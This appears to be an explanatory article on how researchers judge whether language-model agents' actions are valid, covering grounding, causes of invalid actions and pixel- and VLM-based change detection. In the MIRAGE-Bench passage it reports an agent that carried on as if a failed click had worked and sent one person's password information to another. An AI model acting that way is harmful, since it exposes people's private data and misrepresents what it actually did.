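# Keeping language-model agents grounded by checking that their actions cause valid state transitions

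## What is a valid action, and what does it mean for an agent to be grounded?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, chooses actions in a game, website or other software. People use these agents to book meetings, shop and play strategy games. The agents often propose actions that the software cannot carry out, such as picking a card the player does not hold or clicking a button that is not on the screen. One remedy is to check how each action changes the software's state. An action counts as valid if it produces a proper change of state. The agent can drop invalid actions, and researchers can report the share of valid ones as a measure of reliability. Researchers define "valid" in several ways, so the usefulness of this measure depends on the definition.

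### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The environment, the game or software that the agent acts on, produces an observation, such as a paragraph of text or a screenshot. The model receives it and proposes an action. The program executes the action, the environment changes or stays the same, and a new observation starts the next round. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes game agents this way, with actions that range from restricted text commands to sequences of low-level controls.

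A harness is the code that connects the model to the environment. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) compares it to plumbing. Besides passing messages, a harness can check a proposed action and reject it before it reaches the environment, so an agent sometimes has no invalid actions on record only because the harness rejected the ones the model proposed.

In the usual notation, S is the set of possible states of the environment and A is the set of actions. The transition function T maps a state s and an action a to the next state, s′ = T(s, a). A state transition is the step from s to s′. For environments that involve chance, *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines T as giving a probability for each possible next state.

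The agent rarely has access to s itself. It gets an observation, which may show only part of the state. In a text adventure, the state includes the location of every item and monster, while the game prints a description of one room. Desktop software hides even more of its state. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) takes the state of a web browser to include the full structure of the page and the memory its scripts are using, very little of which appears in a screenshot. This kind of set-up is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP (the full definition also includes a reward for the agent). Two different states can therefore look the same on screen. An animation can also change the picture without changing anything important in the state.

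### Acting through an API and acting through the screen

A model can connect to software in two main ways. An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands or state readings that people prepared in advance. A graphical user interface (GUI) is the ordinary screen with its buttons and menus. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An API agent finds the right function in a list that the developers put in its prompt, fills in the date and time, and creates the meeting with one call. A GUI agent has to open the calendar, find the day, fill in the fields and click the save button. The API route is faster and generally more reliable, but it covers only what developers chose to expose. The GUI route works on almost any program with a screen, but it takes more steps and more can go wrong.

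Many GUI agents still get some help, such as access to the accessibility tree, a structured description of the elements on screen. The strictest setting removes this too. The benchmark *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) forbids its agents to read a game's source code, page structure, accessibility data or hidden state, and the game changes only in response to pointer and key input.

SAG-Agent (Tang, Long and colleagues, 2025) plays the card game *Slay the Spire* and the strategy game *Civilization V* under similar limits. Its only sensory input is a screenshot, with no separate software for reading text, and its only outputs are mouse and keyboard operations. An image-segmentation model picks out things that might be clickable, and the agent stores a small picture of each. To build a monument in *Civilization V*, the agent looks for the stored picture of the "Choose Production" button on the current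 screen, clicks the centre of the match, and then does the same for the monument.

This difference affects how an agent finds out that an action was invalid. If an agent calls an API function that doesn't exist, or leaves out a required parameter, it will normally get an error back. A mouse click, however, is a well-formed input anywhere on the screen. If there is nothing to click at that point, usually nothing happens and no error message appears, so a screen-only agent has to work out from screenshots that the click failed.

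### Five tests for an action

In a simple card game, the player has one unit of energy and holds three cards. Strike costs one energy and does six points of damage. Guard costs one and gives five points of armour until the end of the turn. Heavy Blow costs two. The enemy has six health left and will not attack this turn. An agent might attempt any of the following five moves from this position.

| Attempted move | Can be parsed | Is legal | Changes the state | Has the expected effect | Serves the goal |
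|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play Fireball, which is not in the hand | no | no | no | no | no |
| Play Heavy Blow, which costs too much | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Aim for Strike, but open the menu | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Play Guard | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Play Strike | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Playing Fireball when the card is not in the player's hand is a hallucinated action, because it presupposes an object that the current state does not contain. The command fails to parse if the interface looks up card names only in the player's hand. An interface that recognises every card in the game would parse the command and then reject it as illegal, so the boundary between unparseable and illegal commands depends partly on the software's design.

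Heavy Blow is in the hand, and the command to play it makes sense, but the rules forbid it. Lou and colleagues distinguish actions that are merely suboptimal, such as playing Guard, from actions that the environment prohibits, such as playing Heavy Blow.

The menu is harder to classify. The agent meant to play Strike, but its click landed on the wrong part of the screen and opened a menu. The click was a responsive action, meaning one followed by a detected change of state, whether or not anyone wanted the change. Whether it should count as valid depends on which state is meant, because the program's state changed but the state of the fight did not. A click on the bare table is not even responsive, since it breaks no rule but changes nothing.

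Distinguishing the menu from Guard, and Guard from Strike, requires knowing what the agent was trying to do. SAG-Agent handles this with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. After each action, the VLM receives a description of the action and screenshots from before and after it. It is prompted to state the expected change, describe the actual change and judge whether they match. It also judges separately whether the action made progress, and under the prompt, purely preparatory steps such as previewing something don't count. Opening the menu on purpose would therefore match the expected change but not count as progress. A successor system, described in *Evolving Pixel-Based Game Agent* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), also keeps these two judgements separate and raises an action's score only if both are positive.

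Researchers use the word "valid" for different tests. For Lou and colleagues, a valid move is a legal one. In *Interactive Fiction Games*, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) count a command as valid only if a text game's parser recognises it and it changes the state of the game. SAG-Agent's headline reliability figure, the Execution-Responsive Rate, counts predicted actions that lead to "valid state transitions", while Liu and colleagues describe the same measure in terms of "meaningful" transitions. *GenePlan* (2026) calls a whole plan valid only if it reaches the goal. A report that 95% of an agent's actions were valid is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

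The tests can differ greatly in how many commands pass them. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. Perhaps 100 million of those are grammatical commands that the game can parse, and perhaps a hundred of these would change anything in a given situation. These figures are rough and illustrative, but they suggest that parsing is weak evidence that a command will do anything, since only about one parseable command in a million does.

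### Preconditions, effects and the applicability problem

Classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, has an exact account of legality. A state is a set of facts. An action a consists of three further sets: its preconditions pre(a), the facts it adds, add(a), and the facts it deletes, del(a). Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, give the standard definitions. The action is applicable in state s if all its preconditions are among the facts of s, or pre(a) ⊆ s. The next state is then

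T(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which means: take the old facts, remove the deleted ones, put in the added ones, and leave everything else alone.

In the card game, leaving the enemy aside, the starting state is {Strike in hand, Guard in hand, Heavy Blow in hand, energy 1, armour 0}. The preconditions of playing Guard are {Guard in hand, energy 1, armour 0}. All of these hold, so the action is applicable. Playing Guard deletes those three facts and adds {Guard discarded, energy 0, armour 5}. One precondition of playing Heavy Blow is "energy 2", which is not in the state, so that action is not applicable.

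The definition does not require the state to change. If everything an action adds is already true, and it adds back anything it deletes, then s′ = s. For example, switching on a lamp that is already on is legal if the preconditions don't require the lamp to be off, but a check for state change would classify it as invalid.

The action applicability problem is to determine which actions can be taken in a given state. If the preconditions are written down, a program can do this easily by checking each action and keeping those whose preconditions hold. Kokel and colleagues use this method to generate questions for language models. In one, eight people each hold an item, and the model must say whether Zoe can trade a guitar for ice skates with Dave. She can, because she has the guitar and he has the skates. She can't trade the guitar for a necklace with Vic, because Vic is holding a whale instead.

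An agent playing a commercial game from the screen doesn't get a list of each action's preconditions. It also can't rely on classical planning's assumptions that the whole state is visible and that each action has a predictable result. It has to guess the preconditions from what it sees, general knowledge, and the results of its earlier actions. Some researchers instead have a model write a program that checks whether an action is legal.

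### What grounding means

The term "grounding" goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how arbitrary symbols come to mean anything. On this view, a symbol gets its meaning through a stable connection to something outside the system of symbols. That something need not be physical. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) defines grounding in a way that digital environments can satisfy.

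An agent's symbols must be connected to its environment in a way that helps it act. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, use "functional grounding" to mean that a system's internal handling of symbols lets it model, predict and control what happens outside it. They define this relative to a particular environment, so a model could be well grounded in chess but badly grounded in a card game whose rules changed last week.

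*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines "action grounding" as the ability to infer from the state, before acting, whether an action is feasible and what it still needs. In the paper's example, an agent is told to clear a workbench with a mug, a 50 kg cable spool and a coffee stain on it. The agent has to infer from the environment that the spool is too heavy for one agent and that the stain needs a cloth, because this information isn't in the instruction.

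People who build GUI agents often use "grounding" much more narrowly, to mean turning a description of a button into the right screen coordinates. The agent that opened the menu instead of playing Strike failed at grounding in this sense, though it may have understood the card game well.

In the broader sense, an agent is grounded when its choices and expectations fit the actual state of the environment and the effects of its actions. This is a property of the agent across many situations, whereas the five tests apply to single actions. An agent can pass a test by luck or with help. For example, if the harness supplies a list of legal moves and the agent picks from it at random, every move will be legal even though the agent doesn't understand the game.

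Hausknecht and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a trained agent instead of a random one. Their software tried out candidate commands in advance, kept those that changed the game, and let the agent choose only from those. Across 32 text games, the agent still collected an average of only 10.7% of the available points. Its actions changed the games, but mostly not in ways that earned points.

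In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) use household tasks to distinguish executable plans from correct ones. They call a plan executable if the simulator can parse it and every step's preconditions are met. A plan to wander around the house is highly executable but almost never correct. Instructions that a person writes in ordinary language are probably correct, but the simulator often cannot run them because they leave out a step such as opening the fridge.

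There is some evidence that a model which reliably proposes legal actions will not necessarily be good at the rest of planning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds and used statistical analysis to estimate how many separate abilities would explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best explanation used two abilities. The first is judging whether an action is applicable and what it will immediately do, and the second is judging which goals are reachable and what must happen on the way to them. Larger models and longer written reasoning improved the first but left the second roughly unchanged, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the split may look different in the strongest systems.

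Within that first ability, a model can predict the effects of a move well and still be unreliable at identifying which moves are legal. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) used a formal language in which separate rules define the legal moves and the next state. Given a state and a move, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out a fully correct next state in over 95% of cases, averaged over 35 games. Listing all the legal moves was noticeably harder, which is perhaps unsurprising, since it requires a search through every possible move.

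A grounded agent can also fail a test. *ACCORD* (2026) describes an agent that has to order from a shopping cart containing some items the user doesn't want. The grounded agent calls a function that displays the cart, filters the contents, and then orders the matching items. A strict check for state change would mark the first step as invalid because displaying the cart doesn't change it, even though that step keeps the agent from buying the wrong items.

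## Why do language models propose actions that cannot be carried out?

Suppose the agent in the card game tries to play Heavy Blow without enough energy. It may never have checked the cost, because it was told only to win the fight. It may have misread the energy counter or overlooked the energy it spent earlier in the turn. Or it may have meant to play Strike and clicked the wrong card. The failed move looks the same in all four cases, so you can't identify the cause from a log of rejected actions. But the remedies differ. A sharper screenshot might help an agent that misread the counter, but not one that never checked the cost.

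### The instruction leaves out a condition

Wang and colleagues built the GroundAct benchmark to test whether agents notice conditions that their instructions don't mention. It has 1,500 scenarios and 16,592 tasks, set in places such as laboratories, offices and factories. Everything is in text, so a model can't fail by misperceiving an image. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters.

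Some tasks spell out the action, while others leave something for the agent to discover. For example, an agent told to clean a table can use the cleaning action only while it is holding a suitable tool. The table below gives the range of success rates for the ten models that Wang and colleagues treat as frontier models.

| Type of task | Example | What the agent has to work out | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
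| Direct command | Put a named cup on a named table | Only how to get there | 85.2–96.6% |
| Tool use | Clean the table | That it needs a tool, and where one is | 73.4–89.9% |
| Implicit collaboration | Move the dining table | That the table is too heavy for one agent | 77.5–92.5% |
| Attribute reasoning | Move the heaviest cup | Which cup is heaviest | 41.9–77.8% |
| Compound reasoning | Clean the heaviest table | Which table, and which tool | 54.1–79.4% |
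| Compound collaboration | Repair a television together | Which tool, and how to share the work | 32.0–53.0% |

In the paper's main comparison, models succeeded on 85–96% of tasks when the instruction fully specified the action and 29–53% when feasibility depended on facts it didn't mention. The lower range covers only compound collaboration, the hardest category, and the 29% belongs to an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. The best models did much better when only one condition was unstated. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on about 90% of both the tool-use and the implicit-collaboration tasks, compared with 95% of direct commands. So for strong models, most of the drop seems to come from handling several unstated conditions at once.

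These are also success rates for whole tasks, and a failed task need not contain an invalid action. Two runs by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, show the difference. In one, two agents had to move a 100 kg sequencing machine, and each could carry 9 kg. The model told one agent to lift it and received an error message that gave both numbers. On the next turn, it again told a single agent to lift the machine. In the other run, the model had to pick up the heaviest black item in a rack but picked up a silver one, which the environment allowed. Successful runs can contain invalid actions too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the sequencing machine in nine steps, one of which the environment rejected because the agents were not yet in the right room.

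Giving a model the information it lacks can improve its performance on some tasks and worsen it on others. Normally the agents had to explore to find out what was where. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the models the complete environment graph, which lists the rooms, the objects, their properties and how they relate to each other. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate rose from 56.4% to 84.0% on tool-use tasks but fell from 65.4% to 42.5% on implicit collaboration.

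Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that the tasks are hard for different reasons. To clean a table, the agent mainly has to find the cloth, and the map gives its location. When the task is to move a heavy object, the hard part is noticing that the object's weight exceeds the agent's load limit. The map surrounds those two numbers with the properties of everything else in the scenario, about 43 objects on average. This explanation is plausible, but the map also makes the prompt much longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of irrelevant facts from that of length. The loss was smaller for the larger DeepSeek-V3, which fell from 63% to 54%.

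Training on examples had similarly uneven effects. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a larger model's successful runs. Its success rate rose from 0.6% to 76.3% on direct commands, but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on implicit collaboration, where the model has to notice when a load is too heavy.

### The model misreads the state

Sometimes a model acts against facts that are already in its prompt. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies this in agents that work with websites, office software and code. It defines a hallucinated action as one that conflicts with the agent's instructions, the history of its earlier steps or its current observation. Clicking a button that isn't on the page therefore counts, as does repeating a finished step. The definition excludes ordinary mistakes, such as opening the wrong page because the agent doesn't know the software.

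Such mistakes are hard to reproduce because an agent may take a different path each time it runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran agents in six existing test environments and identified six kinds of situation that often led to mistakes. These included impossible goals, ambiguous instructions, pop-ups, and pages that didn't change as expected after a click. They then saved the agent's complete input just before a likely mistake, if it contained enough evidence for a correct decision, and asked each model for the next action. The language model o4-mini produced variations on the saved cases and judged whether each answer was faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

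Among models that completed the whole test, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. Rates were especially high for impossible goals, at 41–65%, while pop-ups misled no model more than 15% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues chose moments when a mistake was likely. Small differences between models are also unreliable, since the judge agreed with human annotators on only about 76% of a 160-case sample. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

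Zhang and colleagues highlight a pattern of presumption. When the page lacks a button the task requires, a model may assume the button exists and try to click it. The researchers suspect this comes from training on open-ended conversation, which encourages plausible completions, but their benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

Many of the hallucinated actions can be carried out. In one case, an agent had to message several people about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open Mark Johnson's chat, but its click command was malformed and the screen stayed on Mike's chat. The agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike. Sending that message was a valid action, and it did more harm than the invalid click that led to it.

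The format of an observation can also make it easier or harder to read. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of games without instructions, so the player must discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game, a maze, in four formats.

| What the model had | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The board as a 64×64 grid of numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
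| An image of the board | 12–24 |
| The image and a description of its structure | 12 |
| The image, the description and the ability to run code | 6 |

A person needs about 10 actions. With the number grid, the model kept running into walls. One likely reason is that vertically adjacent cells are 64 numbers apart in the text, so the model has to reconstruct the layout from 4,096 numbers before it can tell where the walls are.

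This result comes from one trial of one model on one level. The figures are also approximate, because Banwait reports ranges for what should be single counts. Running code changes how the model acts as well as what it sees, so the last improvement doesn't come only from reading the board better. But the gap between the number grid and the image is so large that it probably isn't all chance.

*DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games to use short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. This offers some support for the idea that models struggle with these games partly because grids are hard for them to read. However, some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions couldn't be exact copies and may have been easier to solve as well as easier to read.

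### The model loses track of a changing state

An agent can read every observation correctly and still fail to combine them. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with a small file system. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. At the start, it saw which files were locked. After some of its commands, a background job switched the lock on a random file and announced which file, but not whether it was now locked. The full history stayed in the prompt, so the agent could always work out whether a file was locked by counting its switches.

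When Qwen3-8B had to write its commands without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it could reason in writing before each command, the rate fell to about 2%. Keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt made little further difference, which suggests that the model erred because it didn't reason about the evidence it had when choosing a command, not because it had forgotten that evidence.

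In episodes twice as long, the rate was 28.5% without reasoning and 4.6% with it. Keeping the earlier reasoning did help here, lowering the rate to 1.7%. But old notes can also mislead. Mouseli and Moayedi looked at 75 cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and the background job then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the file in 31 cases when it could see its old notes and in 10 when it couldn't. With both fresh reasoning and the notes, it still did so in 21. In all 21, the job had switched the same file's lock before, and the model got the lock's current state wrong. Numbering the announcements roughly halved this kind of error.

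Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the model's own reasoning with an accurate table of every file's lock and location, but this didn't reproduce the benefit. As with the GroundAct map, having the right facts in the prompt wasn't enough. The main experiments used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the exact rates probably don't apply to much larger ones.

A similar pattern appears over longer sequences of moves in board games. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) reports that about 10% of language models' moves were invalid, with more of them in the middle and late game than in the opening. The paper attributes this to a growing gap between the real position and the model's internal picture of it. That is reasonable, but late positions may also be less familiar from training, and the pattern fits both explanations.

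Invalid actions can also make a long task harder. In an experiment in *The Cost of Failure* (2026), agents resumed a task from the same state with the same number of actions left, and only the history they could see differed. Adding failed actions and error messages to that history lowered their success rate by 1.9–3.8 percentage points more than adding neutral text of the same length. Error messages help agents correct their next action, but an accumulation of them seems to do some harm.

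### The click lands in the wrong place

An agent that acts through the screen can choose the right action but carry it out at the wrong place on the screen. To count these cases, a researcher has to know which target the agent intended. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) counts a failure as a grounding error only if the model's written reasoning identifies the correct target. Grounding here means only turning a target into screen coordinates.

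*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) gives examples of several kinds of misclick. One model picks the right button but clicks the wrong part of it. Another correctly describes where a menu item is but gives coordinates that don't match that description. A third, told to click the link to the left of a heading, clicks the one on the right.

*MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials-science work, reports at least one such error in about 30% of the inspected runs in which the model Doubao-seed-1-8 used a graphical interface. The agent recovered in half of these cases. In one where it didn't, it was trying to compare two spectra but repeatedly misclicked similar-looking toolbar icons, which left 19 data grids open. Each of those clicks was a responsive action because it changed something on the screen.

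Some failures come from the tools that read the screen for the model rather than from the model itself. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 26.3% of the failures it examined to these tools, which passed on evidence that was out of date, didn't exist or belonged to a different target. One desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, always gave its model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. On a screen of a different size, the model would click in the wrong place even if it chose the correct coordinates for the size it was given.

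### Robots that choose between separate options

In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) prove that some invalid actions follow from the design of a class of robot policies that take in images and an instruction and output continuous movements. Such a policy draws a random point z, called a latent variable, and converts it into an action a = π(s, z), where s is the state. Different values of z produce different actions in the same state, so the robot has more than one way of doing a task.

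Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or right, but going straight ahead is forbidden because it would cause a collision. One value of z makes the robot go left, and another makes it go right. As z changes gradually from the first value to the second, the action also changes gradually, so it must pass through the forbidden actions in between. Soh and Lim show that a region of z values leads to forbidden actions, and that the policy therefore has a nonzero probability of choosing one.

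The proof needs four assumptions:

- The possible values of z form one connected space, and the policy can draw from any part of it.
- The action changes continuously with z.
- The valid actions form at least two separate regions, with forbidden actions between them.
- The policy sometimes chooses actions from at least two of these regions.

Soh and Lim also assume that the policy has perfect information about the state, so their result doesn't depend on the policy misreading it. More data or a bigger model doesn't remove the problem as long as the assumptions hold.

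The basic result doesn't say how likely an invalid action is, and the probability could be tiny. A second theorem gives a minimum when z follows a normal distribution. Let W be the width of the forbidden margin around each valid region, and L the fastest rate at which the action can change as z changes. If the robot goes left and right equally often and L applies everywhere, the theorem implies that the probability of an invalid action is at least

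2Φ(W/L) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For W/L = 0.1 this is about 8%, and for W/L = 0.01 about 0.8%. A policy that changes more abruptly can therefore make fewer invalid choices, although abrupt changes tend to make training less stable. It can also avoid the problem by always going left, at the price of losing an option that it may need elsewhere.

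The theorem doesn't carry over directly to a language model that chooses among text commands, because it assumes continuity. Such a model can give "go left" and "go right" a probability of one half each without having to pass through a series of commands in between. Soh and Lim suggest discrete choices as a solution for robots: first choose left or right, then generate the movement. A language model can still choose an invalid command, but for other reasons, such as misreading the state. The theorem also doesn't apply to most screen agents, because they write their click coordinates as digits. An agent that generated mouse positions from a continuous latent variable would be more like the robot. If it sometimes clicked one of two buttons and sometimes the other, it would occasionally click the empty space between them.

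### Which causes have weakened

Models improved quickly during 2026, though unevenly across these causes, and the change is clearest in unfamiliar games. According to *Tycho* (2026), the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness was 0.51% in March 2026, from Claude Opus 4.6. By 22 November it was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2. The scoring squares the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit for that level. A model that spent hundreds of actions walking into walls could not score 81%, so the leading models must have become much better at reading the state, working out the rules or both, though the score doesn't show which.

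Training can also make rejected commands rare in a familiar environment. In *PGPO* (2026), agents trained with a penalty for actions that the environment couldn't parse or refused. In the last 30 training steps, these made up 0.04% of actions in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, and 0.13% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both figures come from the training environments, so they don't show how the agents would do elsewhere.

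A model can start proposing invalid actions again when it is moved to an unfamiliar interface. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models the same 55 desktop tasks through 126 versions of the harness. The versions differed, for example, in how the model had to write a click and how many past screenshots it saw. In one task, Qwen3.8 Flash Next had to insert an audio file into a presentation. It succeeded under one interface, but under another that required plain integers as coordinates, it wrote x=[780] and y=[126], with square brackets. The harness rejected all three of its attempts, and the run ended without any action being carried out.

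Across all the versions, 34% of Kimi K3's runs ended because it couldn't produce a valid response in three tries, and more than half of these failures came at the first decision. In one comparison, the same change of interface lowered Kimi K3's average score from 88% to 33% but raised Qwen3.8 Flash Next's from 29% to 82%. The strongest models' average scores also varied with the harness, from 58% to 94% for GPT-6 Astra and from 14% to 94% for Claude Fable 5, although those gaps also include other effects, such as having less history to work from.

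Format errors are easy to repair. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen3.8 Flash Next an error message after each invalid response, the model produced a valid response within three attempts 98.7% of the time. But 38% of the runs that included such a repair still scored zero.

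## How can a program tell that an action changed the state when there is no API?

A missed click usually produces no error message, so the harness has to infer from screenshots whether the click did anything. This is much easier in text games when a program can read the game's internal state.

### Reading the state directly

Jericho, the software that Hausknecht and colleagues built for their text games, finds the valid commands in a position by trying them out:

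1. Save the game.
2. Take a command template, such as "put ... in ...", and fill the blanks with objects that are present.
3. Run the command.
4. Compare the game's internal record of the world with the record from before. If they differ, add the command to the list of valid ones.
5. Restore the saved game and try the next command.

The internal record is a tree that stores where everything is. An item is stored under the room it is in, or under the player if they are carrying it. If the player takes a lamp, the lamp moves from the room to the player, and Jericho detects the move whatever text the game prints. Looking around prints a long description but moves nothing, so Jericho doesn't count it as a valid action.

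With this method, Jericho occasionally misses a valid command because games keep some facts in variables outside the tree, though Hausknecht and colleagues say this is rare. The method is also slow. A typical game has about 200 templates with up to two blanks each, so ten objects in view give up to 20,000 commands to try on every turn. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) notes that producing the list of valid commands makes the games run much more slowly.

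An agent that sees only the screen has no access to the tree, and it usually can't save and restore the game at will either. To find out what a card does, it has to play the card, and it usually can't undo the result. It also has no templates, so every point on the screen is a possible click. And it can't make the game repeat the same random numbers, so the same action may turn out differently next time. Hausknecht and colleagues call such aids "handicaps" and encourage other researchers to report which ones they use.

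The screen is an imperfect guide to the state. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) point out in *Desktop-Delta Bench* that a saved document may differ from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar, while a blinking cursor changes the picture but doesn't matter. So a program that compares screenshots can report an effect when the action had none (a false positive) or miss a real effect (a false negative).

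### Counting changed pixels

The simplest test measures how much of the screen changed. In SAG-Agent, Tang and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Convert both screenshots to greyscale, so that each pixel has one brightness value from 0 (black) to 255 (white).
2. For each pixel, take the difference between the two values, ignoring the sign.
3. Count the pixels whose difference is more than 30.
4. Divide that count by the total number of pixels.

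The result is a ratio between 0 and 1. The cutoff of 30 is about 12% of the brightness scale. It removes faint flicker, but also faint changes that matter, such as a button that dims slightly. Converting to greyscale also hides some colour changes. Under the usual conversion formula, pure red and a medium green have the same brightness, so a status light that switched between them wouldn't register.

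SAG-Agent uses the ratio in scoring each action. Its successor EPGA, from Liu and colleagues, compares the ratio with three thresholds. EPGA's screenshots are 1280 by 720, or 921,600 pixels. The table shows how many pixels have to change for each threshold, assuming that EPGA counts them the way SAG-Agent does.

| Threshold | What EPGA uses it for | Pixels that must change | Roughly equal to a square of |
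|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | Deciding that a newly tried action had an effect | 13,824 | 118 × 118 |
| 0.08 | Deciding that a newly found object responds to a click | 73,728 | 272 × 272 |
| 0.3 | Suspecting that the game has entered a new phase | 276,480 | 526 × 526 |

For the first two thresholds, EPGA compares the screens before and after it acts. For the third, it compares the current screen with a reference screen it saved earlier, so small changes can add up to a large one. In all three cases, a VLM also examines the screenshots before EPGA stores a new action, object or phase.

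In the card game from earlier, suppose each card measures 150 by 200 pixels and the energy counter measures 40 by 40. When the agent plays Guard, the card leaves the hand and up to 30,000 pixels change, which is about 3.3% of the screen and well above the lowest threshold. The energy counter also drops from 1 to 0, but that changes at most 0.17% of the screen, so an action that changed only the counter would fail the test. A threshold of 1.5% suits an interface where actions move cards or open windows, but not one where they mostly change numbers.

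A program can use a much stricter comparison if the environment never changes on its own. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of games without instructions in which the state changes only when the agent acts, and any animation arrives as a sequence of frames between turns. Some of the games also have an undo action, which gives the agent part of what Jericho's saved games provide.

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, built a program for an early version of ARC-AGI-3 that treats two screens as the same state only if they match exactly. The screen includes a counter of remaining steps that changes after every action, so even walking into a wall would seem to produce a new state. Their program therefore looks for likely status bars and covers them before comparing screens. With this method and a systematic search, it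 solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels without a language model. Covering the bar hides some real information, since in one game the player can pick up objects that refill the counter. The approach also assumes that the whole state is visible and that each action has a predictable result, which is often false for ordinary software.

### Asking a model what the change means

A pixel count can't show whether a change was the intended one, so SAG-Agent and EPGA add the VLM judge described earlier. The judge decides whether the change matches the action's description and whether the action made progress.

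Under EPGA's prompt, the VLM counts a change as a match only if it agrees with the expected change in both type and scale. To judge progress, the VLM names at least three concrete signs of progress towards the goal and answers yes if at least one is clearly present. If the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, it should answer no to both questions.

Answering no when in doubt reduces false positives but increases false negatives. This makes sense for an agent that learns from the answers, because it will tend to repeat a useless action after a mistaken yes, while a mistaken no only denies it credit for a useful one. The rule that preparatory steps don't count as progress can cause trouble if a card takes two clicks to play, one to select it and one to choose a target. The first click alone would count as no progress. EPGA can avoid this by storing the two clicks as a single action.

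Some researchers also use a VLM simply to check whether anything changed. *ProBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, shows a VLM the screens from before and after a click side by side and tells it to label the click invalid if the two images are the same. The check's accuracy depends on how well the VLM spots differences.

### How accurately VLMs judge screen changes

VLMs are bad at spotting small differences. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 VLMs to list the differences between pairs of web page screenshots. In 3,900 pairs, one visual property of one element had been changed, such as its wording, colour or position. The other 500 pairs had no changes.

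The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 40.7% of the changes and falsely reported a change in 1.6% of the pairs that had none. In the hardest third of the pairs, where the changes were smallest, every model found fewer than 23%. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 24.2% across the models, but the two models with no false alarms hardly ever reported a change at all.

Many of these changes were stylistic, and an agent could safely ignore them. The models did better on changes that are more likely to matter to an agent. At best, a model caught 87% of the changes that moved a whole row of elements, but only 70% of the changes in wording.

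Across the 13 types of change, the number of changed pixels had almost no correlation with how often the models noticed the change (r = −0.08). Models usually missed a change in line spacing, which affects many pixels, but often noticed a changed word, which affects few. A program that checked whether any pixel differed should have sorted all 4,400 pairs correctly into changed and unchanged, but it couldn't have identified what changed. So it seems sensible to find changes by comparing pixels and then have a VLM interpret them.

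Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, tried this with agents that use desktop software. Their method has three steps:

1. A program compares the two screenshots, draws a numbered box around each region that changed, and marks where the agent clicked.
2. A VLM describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant ones, such as an updated clock. It knows where the agent clicked but not what the agent was trying to do, which makes it less likely to report what it expects to see.
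3. In a separate call, the VLM receives the agent's intention, the descriptions and the screenshots, and judges whether the action succeeded.

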